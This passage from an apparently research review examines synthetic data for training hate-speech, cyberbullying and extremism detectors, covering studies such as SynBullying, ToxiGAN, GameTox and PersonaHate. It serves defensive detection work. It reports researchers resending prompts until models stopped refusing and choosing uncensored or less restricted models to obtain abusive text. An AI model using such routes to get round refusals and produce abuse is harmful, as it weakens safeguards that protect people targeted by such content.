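The softening seen in paraphrases can largely disappear when the model has no safeguards. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, checked whether synthetic harmful text could replace real text in their tests of AI assistants. They took 200 posts from the anonymous forum 4chan that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, had labelled harmful. Uncensored language models rewrote the posts, and the API labelled 184 of the rewrites (92%) harmful.

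In the paraphrasing study by Casula and colleagues, a classifier accepted only about 5% to 12% of the hateful paraphrases. Safety training can't explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different posts, instructions and classifiers. Chu and colleagues also tried to keep the meaning close to the original, while Casula and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase. Still, the higher figure from Chu and colleagues shows that rewording a hostile post doesn't always make it harmless.

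The API, rather than people, judged whether the posts remained harmful. In another part of the study, its labels matched those of human annotators on 81% of 600 model responses. Chu and colleagues didn't compare the vocabulary of the posts before and after rewriting, or train a detector on the rewrites. The API could have labelled all 184 rewrites harmful even if most of them contained the same swear word.

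### Why repetition can outlast refusal

Models also repeat themselves on subjects that safety training isn't meant to suppress. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took versions of models from two families at successive stages of training and asked them 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. After the first stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions, the answers to most questions were already very similar in meaning. Later stages, including training on people's preferences, increased the similarity only modestly.

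Fortier and colleagues then tested models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. When asked only to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 8B gave varied answers, from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful offer of help, as an assistant's answer might, 87% of its metaphors described time as a river. The model had evidently learned this preference during its initial training, and changing the prompt's wording was enough to bring it out. The researchers conclude that later training reveals and strengthens such preferences but doesn't create them.

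Insults could follow the same pattern. A model may be able to produce hundreds of them but still use the most likely one each time it writes something offensive, even after researchers have removed its refusals. This would also fit the richer vocabulary that Wullach and colleagues got from GPT-2, which had no instruction training and wrote from an empty prompt. But these experiments did not test insults directly, and insults may not behave like metaphors.

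Fortier and colleagues also found that unusual wording was hard to teach. They added one food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, to the fine-tuning data, and the model adopted none of them. In a separate test with time, the model adopted an implausible metaphor only after the data included five to seven copies of it. If the same is true of rare slurs, a generator fine-tuned on real posts could still leave out a slur that appears in only one post.

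The way a model chooses each word can also reduce variety. Pletenev and colleagues used a setting called min-p, which they expected to make the text more varied. It discards any candidate for the next word or word fragment that is less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. This lets the model choose moderately likely words instead of always taking the top one, but it can exclude rare insults.

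Generating more text is an inefficient way to reduce this repetition. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared human answers to general questions with answers from 12 language models, and found that vocabulary grew more slowly in every model's text than in the human text. They described this growth with Heaps' law, V(n) = K × n^β, where *V* is the number of different words in a text of *n* words, and *K* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. As an illustration, making a collection ten times larger multiplies its vocabulary by about 4 if *β* is 0.6, but by only about 3.2 if *β* is 0.5.

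Heaps' law also makes the insult counts in the detoxification experiment harder to compare. A larger dataset will normally contain a greater number of different insults, and Pletenev and colleagues don't give the sizes of their training sets. Some of the variety in the film-review sets may be due to their size.

Narrow output is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some combinations of model and dataset produce text that is more varied than the text it should resemble. Synthetic datasets can also differ greatly in vocabulary size. In samples of 5,000 texts each, *PersonaHate* had 25,129 different words and an earlier synthetic hate-speech dataset had 13,593.

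### ToxiGAN: leaving the abuse to another network

ToxiGAN avoids both refusals and the few insults that language models tend to repeat, because its language model generates only neutral text and small networks trained on real posts generate the abuse. Li and colleagues tested how much the neutral text contributed. A BERT detector's average F1 for the toxic classes was 44.3 without either the neutral text or the training step that made the abusive text less similar to it, almost the same as with no added text. The score was 45.7 with the neutral text but without that step, and 46.7 with the full method.

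The researchers tested the method on tweets, Discord chats, Reddit conversations and HateXplain. They kept half of each training set and replaced the other half with generated or altered text. The table shows average scores across the four datasets, in percent. Back-translation means translating a post into German and back into English. The prompt included five real examples from the category in only one of the two Mistral rows.

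| Text added to the real posts | BERT, F1 for toxic classes | BERT, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, F1 for toxic classes | RoBERTa, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| The missing real posts | 46.4 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 57.6 |
| Copies of the real posts | 44.6 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 55.6 |
| Back-translated posts | 45.6 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 44.4 | 54.0 | 46.6 | 55.5 |
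| Mistral 7B, five examples | 45.5 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 57.3 |

ToxiGAN came close to the result with real posts and, with BERT, slightly exceeded it. It beat back-translation by only about one point in F1 for the toxic classes. Adding text from GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, made both detectors perform worse than adding nothing.

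Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the prompted text too mild. Comparing Mistral with GPT-4o gives this explanation limited support. Mistral had fewer safeguards, but without examples it did about as well as GPT-4o, slightly better with BERT and slightly worse with RoBERTa. Adding five real examples raised Mistral's F1 by more than a point with both detectors, so real examples may have mattered as much as weaker safeguards.

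The effect of prompted text also varied greatly between datasets. On tweets labelled for racism and sexism, adding text from GPT-4o raised BERT's F1 for the toxic classes from 68.1 to 72.6. Adding ToxiGAN's text gave 72.2, and adding the missing real posts gave 69.7. On HateXplain, adding GPT-4o's text lowered F1 from 34.6 to 29.3. A general tendency to write mild text doesn't explain this difference.

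Li and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity classifier on ToxiGAN's output and found it at least as toxic as the real posts, but they published no such scores for the prompted models, which would have allowed a direct comparison. They also tested each detector on posts from the same source as its training data. This favours ToxiGAN, whose networks had learned to imitate that source, and does not show whether its text would help a detector recognise insults from other sources.

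## Simulated cyberbullying among teenagers

Language models can exaggerate abuse as well as soften it. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025), in *SynBullying*, asked three models to write group chats in which teenagers bully a classmate, and compared them with chats role-played by students. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote almost no swear words, while xAI's Grok-2 used them more often than the students did. Detectors trained only on either model's chats did badly on the students' messages. Meta's Llama-3.3 came closest to the students on average, but its characters still behaved differently from the students' characters.

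### Why real conversations are scarce

Researchers usually define cyberbullying as repeated, intentional aggression against someone with less power. "Nobody asked you" can be a joke between friends or the tenth attack of the evening, so a researcher needs to see the whole conversation. Teenagers often have these conversations in private groups, and WhatsApp's encryption prevents outsiders from reading them. Because the participants are minors, researchers also need consent from parents and agreement from the children. Annotators have to read the messages, and sharing them could expose a victim again.

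Public platforms are a poor source of data on teenage cyberbullying. Verma, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BullyBench* that one of the most detailed cyberbullying datasets comes from ASK.fm, a semi-anonymous question-and-answer site where nobody can verify that the writers were young.

*SynBullying* therefore used a role-play in which Italian students aged 12 and 13 had acted out bullying in WhatsApp groups, playing the victim, the bullies and the supporters of each side. Each group received one of four scenarios, such as a shy boy inviting his class to his ballet performance, or a student telling a teacher that classmates had brought cigarettes to school. The role-play produced 10 conversations with 2,192 messages, which professional linguists later translated into English. Expert annotators labelled 664 of them (30.3%) harmful.

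The studies call this dataset "authentic", but the children who wrote the messages were pretending, and translators chose the English wording. Students who know that researchers will read their messages may hold back or overact. A model that swears more than these students did therefore doesn't necessarily swear more than teenagers do in private.

Verma and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *SynBullying*, criticise scripted role-play as unrealistic and potentially distressing for minors. They instead had twelve Irish teenagers aged 15 and 16 work individually on 15 written bullying scenarios. Each teenager added messages in which bystanders made the situation worse or defended the victim, and later participants could reorder what earlier ones had written. This avoids having children act out bullying each other, but the conversations are still invented.

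### What the synthetic chats were worth

In an earlier study, *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to label messages as harmful or harmless. They compared detectors trained on the students' messages with detectors trained on messages from language models, testing both on the students' messages. They also tried a mixed approach, in which a model labelled the students' messages.

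| Training data | Accuracy on the students' messages |
|---|---|
| None (always answering "harmless") | about 69.7% |
| 20% of the students' messages | 73.7% |
| Synthetic messages, labelled by a model | 75.8% |
| Students' messages, labelled by a model | 79.1% |
| 50% of the students' messages | 79.4% |
| All the students' training messages, labelled by people | 81.5% |

The scores make the synthetic result look closer to the best one than it is, because a program that never flags anything already scores 69.7%. Training on the students' messages improved on that by 11.8 points, and training on synthetic messages improved on it by 6.1, about half as much. The synthetic result falls between the results for 20% and 50% of the real training data. Interpolating between them suggests that all the synthetic text helped about as much as 30% of the real messages, or at most about 660 messages.

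Replacing the human labels with a model's labels lowered the score by 2.4 points, and replacing the messages as well lowered it by another 3.3. If these differences are reliable, wrong labels caused a substantial part of the drop and less realistic text caused the rest. A developer who can collect real messages but can't pay annotators would do better to have a model label them than to have it write new ones.

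The test conditions also favoured the synthetic data, because the models wrote the training chats about the same four scenarios that the students had acted out in the test messages. A school's group chats would contain quarrels that the prompts did not cover.

#### High scores on synthetic validation data

Detectors trained on synthetic messages scored above 90% when validated on other synthetic messages. A developer without real messages would see only this score and could expect far better results than the 75.8% the detector achieved on the students' messages.

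The validation messages came from the same kind of generator and prompt as the training messages, so a detector can use phrases the model favours to predict the label in both. Real messages are harder to classify. In an earlier annotation project, people labelling messages as harmful or harmless had an agreement score of only 0.69, so a detector that scores above 90% on such a task has probably been given unusually easy examples.

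Developers also use validation scores to decide when to stop training and which version of a detector to keep. If the validation messages are synthetic, developers may keep the version that best recognises patterns in the output of the model that generated them. Even a few hundred real messages would be valuable for validation, and a developer who has them should probably reserve some instead of using them all for training.

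### Results for each generator

*SynBullying* used the same generation prompt as the earlier study. The prompt described the purpose as research on cyberbullying detection, assigned roles to 11 fictional students, and asked for at least 100 messages with "profanity and strong language". When a model refused, the researchers sent the prompt again until they had 40 conversations from each model. This kept refusals from reducing the number of conversations, but a model could still write mild messages when it complied.

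A later version of GPT-4o then labelled every message. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on the students' messages, and the two agreed 83.3% of the time. It found 548 of the 664 harmful messages but also marked 249 harmless ones as harmful. This check doesn't measure how accurate the labels are on synthetic chats, including those GPT-4o wrote.

The table shows how BERT detectors performed on the students' messages. The last three columns are estimated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming both were calculated over all 2,192 messages with the human labels.

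| Training data | Accuracy | F1, harmful class | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' messages | 80.7% | 68.2 | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 49.0 | 60% | 73% | 37% |
| Grok-2 | 57.7% | 50.5 | 55% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3 | 71.9% | 53.4 | 30% | 53% | 54% |
| Students and GPT-4o | 78.1% | 65.8 | 34% | 70% | 62% |
| Students and Grok-2 | 80.6% | 67.7 | 30% | 67% | 68% |
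| Students and Llama-3.3 | 81.2% | 68.7 | 30% | 68% | 69% |

The detectors trained on GPT-4o's and Grok's chats had F1 scores only slightly above the 46.5 that flagging every message would give. The detector trained on Llama's chats was the best of the three, but its accuracy was only two points higher than never flagging anything would give. These results are much weaker than the 75.8% in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of what the prompt can achieve.

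Adding Llama's synthetic chats to the students' messages raised accuracy by half a point, while adding Grok's made almost no difference and adding GPT-4o's lowered it by 2.6 points. Kazemi and colleagues averaged at least ten training runs for each result, but a half-point gain on ten conversations is too small to rely on.

#### Why the detectors flagged so much

If the estimates are right, the detector trained on GPT-4o's chats failed mainly because it flagged too many harmless messages, much like the detectors trained on unfiltered paraphrases. GPT-4o labelled 34.5% of the messages in its own chats harmful, but an automatic toxicity classifier flagged only 2.0% of them. Most of the harmful examples the detector learned from must therefore have contained little openly abusive language.

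The labelling procedure probably made this worse. GPT-4o received whole conversations with each speaker's role, such as "BULLY1". In an example in its instructions, a bully's remark that the victim is "such a genius" counts as a harmful insult because it is sarcastic. BERT received each message without the role or the rest of the conversation, so it had to learn to label such compliments as harmful. The students' chats also contained sarcasm, but they had enough open insults for a detector to learn from.

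Grok's chats contained a lot of open abuse, yet the detector trained on them flagged almost as much. One likely reason is that 53.6% of Grok's messages were labelled harmful, which tends to make a detector flag more. Training detectors on data with the same proportion of harmful messages from each generator would show how much this mattered.

#### A blind spot or wrong labels?

The researchers also trained a detector on the students' messages and tested it on the synthetic chats. Its F1 for harmful messages was 75.7 on Grok's chats, 61.7 on Llama's and 37.9 on GPT-4o's. By the same kind of calculation, it caught about 73% of the messages labelled harmful in Grok's chats but only 28% in GPT-4o's. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that detectors trained only on human text often miss the quieter hostility in GPT-4o's chats.

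That may be partly true, since exclusion and sarcasm can hurt without insults. But many of the missed messages may not have been harmful. GPT-4o tended to label too many of the students' messages as harmful, and people who later read excerpts from its chats found no cyberbullying in a third of them. Human labels for the missed messages would show whether the detector or GPT-4o was wrong.

### Too little swearing and too much

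The team compared the same chats more closely in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), examining how each role behaved and having people judge excerpts. The table combines results from this study and *SynBullying*. A token is a word or a similar unit of text.

| | Students | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
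| Messages | 2,192 | 4,770 | 3,960 | 3,300 |
| Tokens per message | 8.3 | 9.3 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| Swear words per 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Messages a classifier flagged as toxic | 19.2% | 2.0% | 39.8% | 15.4% |
| Messages GPT-4o labelled harmful | 36.4% | 34.5% | 53.6% | 38.6% |
| Excerpts in which people found cyberbullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

Although the prompt asked for profanity, GPT-4o's rate implies roughly a dozen swear words in 4,770 messages, compared with about 140 in the students' 2,192. Its general vocabulary was still the most varied, scoring 75.5 on the lexical diversity measure MTLD, compared with 56.3 for the students and about 52 for each of the other models. A developer who checked only general variety would have preferred GPT-4o's chats, which had the least swearing. These counts also don't show whether the models repeated a few insults, as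 models without refusals did in the detoxification experiment.

Among bullies, the profanity rate was 8.73 for the students, 37.64 for Grok and 8.91 for Llama, with GPT-4o far lower. The 2026 paper defines the rate as swear words per 100 tokens, but these numbers are far too high to fit the overall rates in the table. They would fit if they were percentages of messages. In that case, Grok's bullies swore in more than a third of their messages, about four times as often as the students' bullies.

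Message length accounts for some of this difference. Grok's messages were twice as long as the students', so each was more likely to contain a swear word. Per token, Grok's messages contained about 1.7 times as many swear words as the students'.

Llama's longer messages also make its swearing look more realistic than it was. Its bullies swore in almost the same share of messages as the students' bullies, but across all roles Llama used a third as many swear words per token as the students. Among the bullies' supporters, 3.0% of Llama's messages contained swearing, compared with 7.6% of the students'. A developer who compared only the share of bullies' messages with swearing would have missed both differences.

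#### What the annotators saw

One social scientist and two computer scientists read 99 excerpts of 20 messages each, without knowing which came from a model. The excerpts were taken from the beginning, middle and end of each conversation, with 27 from the students' conversations and 24 from each model. By majority vote, the readers found cyberbullying in 16 of the 24 GPT-4o excerpts and in every excerpt from the other sources.

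The exact share for GPT-4o is uncertain because all 24 excerpts came from eight conversations. An excerpt without cyberbullying could also come from a conversation that contained it elsewhere. But the students' excerpts were equally short, and the annotators found cyberbullying in all of them.

The annotators also rated realism from 1 to 5. Llama's chats averaged 4.36 for plausibility as exchanges between teenagers, nearly the same as the students' 4.38, while GPT-4o scored 4.11 and Grok 4.04. Grok scored 4.71 for how plausibly the characters behaved for their roles, higher than the students' 4.51, possibly because bullies who constantly insult people are easier to recognise as bullies than real ones.

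These ratings do little to distinguish the sources. Almost all of them were 4 or 5, and the annotators' agreement about realism was close to zero after correcting for chance. A second measure, which corrects for such lopsided ratings, shows high agreement, but mostly because everyone gave high marks. Llama's near-identical realism score therefore doesn't show that a detector would learn the same things from its chats.

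### Who attacks, who defends and who jokes

The victim's defenders were much gentler in the synthetic chats than in the students' chats, where they often retaliated and swore more than the victims did. GPT, which the researchers used to classify each message by its purpose, labelled 19.8% of the student defenders' messages as commands or accusations, compared with 9.1% of the student bullies' messages.

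Apologies and defences made up 71% of the defenders' messages in GPT-4o's chats, 81% in Llama's and 99% in Grok's, compared with 25% in the students' chats. Defenders also wrote a larger share of all messages in GPT-4o's chats than in the students' (43% compared with 29%), while bullies wrote a smaller share (18% compared with 29%). A detector trained on the models' chats would get few examples of people who are abusive while defending a friend.

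All the models' characters also addressed each other less directly than the students did. "You" and related words made up 7.5% of the tokens in the student bullies' messages, compared with 6.0% for Llama's bullies, 4.9% for Grok's and 3.6% for GPT-4o's.

Grok's chats also contained less joking than the students'. GPT classified 13.3% of the student bullies' messages and 16.3% of their supporters' messages as humorous, compared with about 3% for both groups in Grok's chats. Grok exaggerated the swearing but left out most of the joking, so a single scale from mild to severe can't describe how its chats differed from the students'. GPT-4o, which wrote almost no swear words, came much closer on humour, at 10.7% for bullies and 9.2% for their supporters.

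The students also joked in 5.4% of the messages defending the victim, compared with between 0% and 0.14% for the models. If joking appears almost only on the bullies' side in the training data, a detector could learn to treat jokes as a sign of bullying. These percentages are less certain than the counts of swear words because GPT assigned the humour labels, and sarcasm is hard even for people to recognise.

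#### Different kinds of abuse

General insults were the most common kind of abuse in every dataset, at 41.9% in the students' chats. Curses and exclusion followed at 19.7%, then defamation at 10.8% and sexist insults at 8.4%. Grok and Llama wrote too many sexist insults and insults about relatives. Grok also wrote racist insults, which were absent from the students' chats. Llama wrote too little defamation, body-shaming and encouragement of the bullies.

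Kazemi and colleagues compared the mixtures of labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. GPT-4o's mixture was closest to the students', at 0.032, followed by Grok's at 0.074 and Llama's at 0.080. GPT-4o also came closest to the students' overall share of harmful messages, yet the detector trained on its chats performed worst, so matching the proportions of labels is evidently not enough if the messages are unrealistic.

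GPT-4o's labels are also unreliable for some kinds of abuse. Against human labels on the students' messages, its F1 was 71 for insults about relatives but only 11 for defamation. Human annotators in the earlier project had an agreement score of 0 on defamation. The excess of insults about relatives is therefore better supported than Llama's shortage of defamation.

#### How hostility develops

The researchers divided each conversation into 20 equal parts and averaged the toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, in each part to track how hostility changed over time. The students' chats began at about 0.23 to 0.26, rose to another peak of 0.26 near the middle, and fell to between 0.13 and 0.16 at the end.

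| | Correlation with the students' curve | Typical gap per part | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| Grok-2 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The typical gap is the published distance between the two curves divided by the square root of 20. GPT-4o's toxicity rose and fell at roughly the same points as the students' but stayed far lower. Llama's was close to the students' level and followed a broadly similar pattern. Grok's was much higher than the students' and tended to move in the opposite direction, although a correlation of −0.33 across only 20 points could be due to chance.

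Grok looks almost as realistic as Llama by Jensen–Shannon divergence alone. The measure rescales each curve so its parts add up to 1, which removes any difference in overall level. It can also stay low when one curve rises and the other falls, as long as neither changes much. The same problem affects the comparison of swearing between roles. Grok's divergence there was only 0.007 because its bullies swore most and its victims least, as in the students' chats.

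The students' curve is uncertain because it averages ten conversations of very different lengths. One had fewer than ten messages, while the four about the ballet performance had 1,077 in total. A few heated exchanges in the longest conversations could have produced the middle peak.

Errors in timing would matter most for a detector that reads whole conversations and warns a moderator before the bullying gets worse. The BERT detectors in *SynBullying* classified each message separately, so their scores don't measure how much worse such a detector would perform if it were trained on synthetic chats.

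## Extremist language with very few real examples

Synthetic text could help most where real examples are rarest, but its effect is also hardest to measure there. In a 2026 competition to classify abusive messages from an online game, several teams had language models write extra extremist messages because the training data contained only 24 real ones. The test data contained three, too few to show whether any detector had improved at recognising extremism.

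### Why extremist text is hard to collect and understand

Extremist messages are a tiny part of most online conversation, and moderators try to remove them quickly. In *GameTox*, Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025) collected 53,000 chat messages from the game World of Tanks and found almost none that were extremist. They note that companies often moderate or automatically suppress the most severe messages. Holding or sharing extremist material can also be illegal in some countries, and platforms' terms limit what researchers may share. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* lists a US database of extremist crimes among the resources with restricted access.

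Another obstacle is that extremist groups develop a cryptolect, a vocabulary that outsiders don't understand. On a forum for "incels", a misogynistic movement of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, "roping" means suicide. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 mistranslated the word in one post as forming romantic relationships. Groups also give ordinary words hidden meanings, keep inventing new terms, and use their vocabulary in harmless conversation.

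The researchers gathered 19.4 million posts from the incel forum and Stormfront, and they share the posts only with verified researchers. They picked 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and experts identified 1,401 of the incel words and 399 of the Stormfront words as part of the group's own language. The best of the seven language models they tested recognised these words with an F1 of 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. Flagging every candidate word would have scored about 63% and 23%, so the two results are closer than they look.

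The models defined terms much more accurately when they saw examples of their use. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the incel terms without context, but 90.3% when it saw ten posts that used each term. A developer with 24 extremist messages in total can't supply that much context.

### RAKSHAK and the GameTox competition

In the competition, 35 teams had to sort the GameTox messages into six classes: harmless, insults, other offensive text, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism. Teams were ranked by macro-F1, so extremism counted for a sixth of the score even though it made up 0.06% of the 42,959 training messages.

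GameTox's extremism label covers white supremacy and recruitment for extremist groups, but also repeated sharing of political or religious beliefs. The examples in its guidelines include the single words "nazis" and "muslim". ChatGPT suggested a label for each message before a person checked it. A detector may therefore score well on this class without recognizing coded propaganda.

Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, describe RAKSHAK, a detector that came seventh in the competition with a macro-F1 of 0.588. They fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on the competition's messages and 16,225 abusive comments from an older dataset. None of the older comments fitted the extremism class, so a language model wrote 100 messages for it, which made four-fifths of the class synthetic. The extremist terms in these messages came from a list based on the 24 real messages rather than from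 the model.

Karki and colleagues also trained two simpler versions of RAKSHAK. A basic detector scored 0.525, adding the older comments raised the score to 0.551, and RAKSHAK's more elaborate training raised it to 0.588. All three versions used the 100 synthetic messages, so the results don't show what those messages contributed. The paper gives no separate score for extremism. Karki and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic messages were cleaner than real game chat and that they didn't formally check whether any exactly matched a test message.

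Two other teams published scores with and without synthetic text, but only for all six classes together. In *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 631 messages for four rare classes, including 207 for extremism. In *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, Pulipaka (2026) first had a model write messages directly, but found them too generic for the short, slangy chat and switched to paraphrasing real ones. The final training set included 36 paraphrases of extremist messages.

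| | Synthetic extremist messages | Macro-F1 without synthetic text | Macro-F1 with synthetic text | Final macro-F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guragain and colleagues | 207 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.644 | 3rd |
| Pulipaka | 36 | 0.597 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 4th |
| Karki and colleagues | 100 | not published | 0.588 | 0.588 | 7th |

Guragain and colleagues' final score is higher because they combined two detectors and added hand-written rules. The winning system, described in *syuhhh@EEUCA 2026* (Shi, Wang and Zhao, 2026), also used model-generated text for the rare classes and scored 0.704. The systems differed in too many other ways for the ranking to show how much the synthetic text helped.

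#### What three test messages can show

Only Pulipaka published a score for extremism. The detector flagged four of the 5,375 test messages as extremist, including all three that actually were. This gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. The detector's F1 was far lower for threats (0.33) and for hate and harassment (0.43).

The result supports few conclusions because the test included only three extremist messages. A detector that catches only half of all extremist messages would catch all three in one test out of eight. Pulipaka also found that 40.2% of the training messages were exact duplicates. If the test messages repeat training messages as often, the detector may have seen some of the three during training.

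Such a small class can also change the overall score considerably. If Pulipaka's detector had missed one of the three, its F1 for extremism would have dropped to 0.67 and its macro-F1 by 0.032, more than the 0.026 it gained from the paraphrases. If Guragain and colleagues' detector had caught two extremist messages instead of one, with no false alarms, its F1 for the class would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8. That alone would have added 0.05 to macro-F1, almost exactly the gain they reported. The improvement may have come from other classes, but nobody can tell without separate scores for each class.

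Pulipaka's other results also suggest that chance played a large part. Paraphrases helped only when they made up 5% of the training data. At 7% the score fell to 0.465, below the 0.597 without paraphrases, but at 10% it rose to 0.585. Pulipaka concludes that 5% is a narrow optimum. Random variation seems at least as likely an explanation, given how few test messages the rare classes had and how irregularly the scores moved. On the validation data, the detector scored 0.655 without paraphrases and 0.627 with 5%, so a developer relying on validation scores would have left the paraphrases out.

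#### Was the generator too mild?

Guragain and colleagues warn that Claude's safety training may have kept it from writing realistic toxic messages, especially extremist ones. They suggest trying a less restricted model such as Grok, but didn't compare the two. Grok may not solve the problem, since Grok-2 swore more than the students did in the cyberbullying experiment. None of these teams published a comparison of their synthetic extremist messages with real ones, so it is unclear whether the models sanitized the language.

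### A vocabulary grown from 24 messages

A detector trained this way may learn the terms in the 24 messages and their variants, but miss messages from a movement that uses other terms. None of the GameTox teams tested this, so it remains an inference from how they made the data. A list that starts with a few messages about Nazis can grow to include misspellings and related words, but is unlikely to include the vocabulary of incels or jihadists unless the original messages mention them.

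Synthetic data could miss much of the vocabulary of even a single movement. Experts confirmed 1,401 incel terms, of which 570 contain one of seven common word parts, such as "-cel" or "-maxx". A developer who knew those parts could guess many of the 570, but would have to find the other 831 some other way.

Guragain and colleagues' quality check probably narrowed the vocabulary further. They kept a synthetic message only if it was similar enough to a real one, and measured similarity using only words typical of particular classes in the training data. A message whose extremist terms were all new would have shared none of these words with the real messages, so the check would have rejected it. Classifier filtering might also reject such a message.

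There is some evidence against the inference. De Kock and colleagues further trained an encoder to fill in missing words in posts from Stormfront, the incel forum, or both. They then trained and tested it to detect radical content in a separate set of real texts, mainly jihadist and far-right. The extra training raised the best macro-F1 scores by 3.6% and 5.2% on two tasks, and it helped even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology. Some features of extremist language therefore seem to carry over between movements. But the extra training used about nine million real posts from each forum, which contain far more than a list of terms, so 100 short synthetic messages might not have the same effect.

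Researchers could test the inference directly by removing everything related to one movement from both the real and the synthetic training data, then measuring recall on real posts from that movement. They would need a similar detector trained without synthetic text for comparison, and many more than three test messages. The next section describes experiments on adapting detectors to new hate topics, which come closer to this design.

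Outside the competition, hardly any studies from 2025 or 2026 train an extremism detector on model-written text and test it on real posts. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* is one of the nearest, although it detects hate speech rather than extremism. Its training data included 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, which the researchers expanded by swapping words, adding typing errors and paraphrasing automatically. They deliberately left important hate words and group names unchanged, so the method wasn't designed to add new extremist terms.

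A simple detector based on word counts improved from 89.7% accuracy on Stormfront to 98.2% with the expanded data. The original score was only slightly better than the 89.1% it would have scored by calling every sentence harmless. The test data also resembled the training data, so the detector might do much worse on another movement's posts.

### How much extremist text have generators seen?

A language model that writes unconvincing extremist text may still have seen many examples of it. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimate that about one in 2,000 documents in Dolma, a large public collection of training text for language models, contains extremist narratives or hate speech. Dolma has roughly five billion documents apart from computer code, so the estimate implies about 2.5 million such texts. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be 250,000.

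The researchers had four language models screen a random sample of 200,000 documents using three definitions of extremism. GPT-4o mini then checked the documents each model flagged. The most cautious screening model, Google's Gemma 4, flagged 390 documents when it could apply any of the three definitions, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the confirmed texts and classified 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech without extremist narratives. The rest included news reports and political texts that were impossible to judge without more context. If about half of the confirmed documents were extremist or hateful, the sample contained about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000.

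Much of the uncertainty comes from those 30 texts. If they were a simple random sample of the 217, the true rate among the confirmed documents could plausibly lie between one in 1,300 and one in 2,700. Counting only the texts classified as extremist, and not other hate speech, would give roughly one in 2,800. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they didn't check the documents that the screening models had rejected. Those models would be especially likely to miss coded language.

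Based on the estimate, a model trained on similar data has probably seen some extremist language. The estimate doesn't show that the model has learned what the coded terms mean, and Llama's mistake with "roping" is a reason to doubt it. Developers of other models may also have filtered their data more strictly than Dolma's developers did.

Some extremist movements are probably better represented than others. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of banned terrorist organisations focus on jihadist groups. A sample of 30 is too small to show that jihadist material is absent, but a generator trained on Dolma may well have seen much more white-supremacist than jihadist text.

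A model may also know extremist language but refuse to write it. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of requests for which a model produced extremist content ranged from 3% for a version of Llama 3 to 97% for a version of Gemma. Even a model that complies may use outdated terms, because extremist groups keep inventing new ones after its training data ends.

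## Generating hate speech in the voices of thousands of invented speakers

*PersonaHate* (November 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that generated text can train a hate-speech detector. Researchers in Germany had eight language models write in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, then trained detectors only on that text. The best encoder, DeBERTa-v3, reached an average F1 of 77.5 on four benchmarks, though it did much better on the machine-written benchmark than on the three human-written ones. Training four existing hate-speech detectors on the same text improved their scores on human-written posts by two points at most.

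### From speaker profiles to labelled texts

A speaker profile is a short description of a person's background, opinions and way of talking. To create some of the profiles, the researchers selected 305,616 long, hostile posts from 2016 to 2019 on 4chan's politics board and had GPT-4o describe the likely author of each. The posts themselves did not enter the training data. The researchers also added 200,000 general profiles from a public collection called PersonaHub.

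The researchers used farthest point sampling to choose a small but varied set of profiles. The procedure starts with a random profile and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. Random sampling would mostly have picked common types, such as the angry political commentator. The final set had 1,285 profiles based on 4chan and 1,000 general ones.

Each generator then wrote short passages in every speaker's voice about 34 groups, including Muslims and people with impaired hearing. Half the requests were for positive views, so the harmless examples name the same groups as the hateful ones. A detector trained on such data should be less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. Paraphrasing can strengthen that association.

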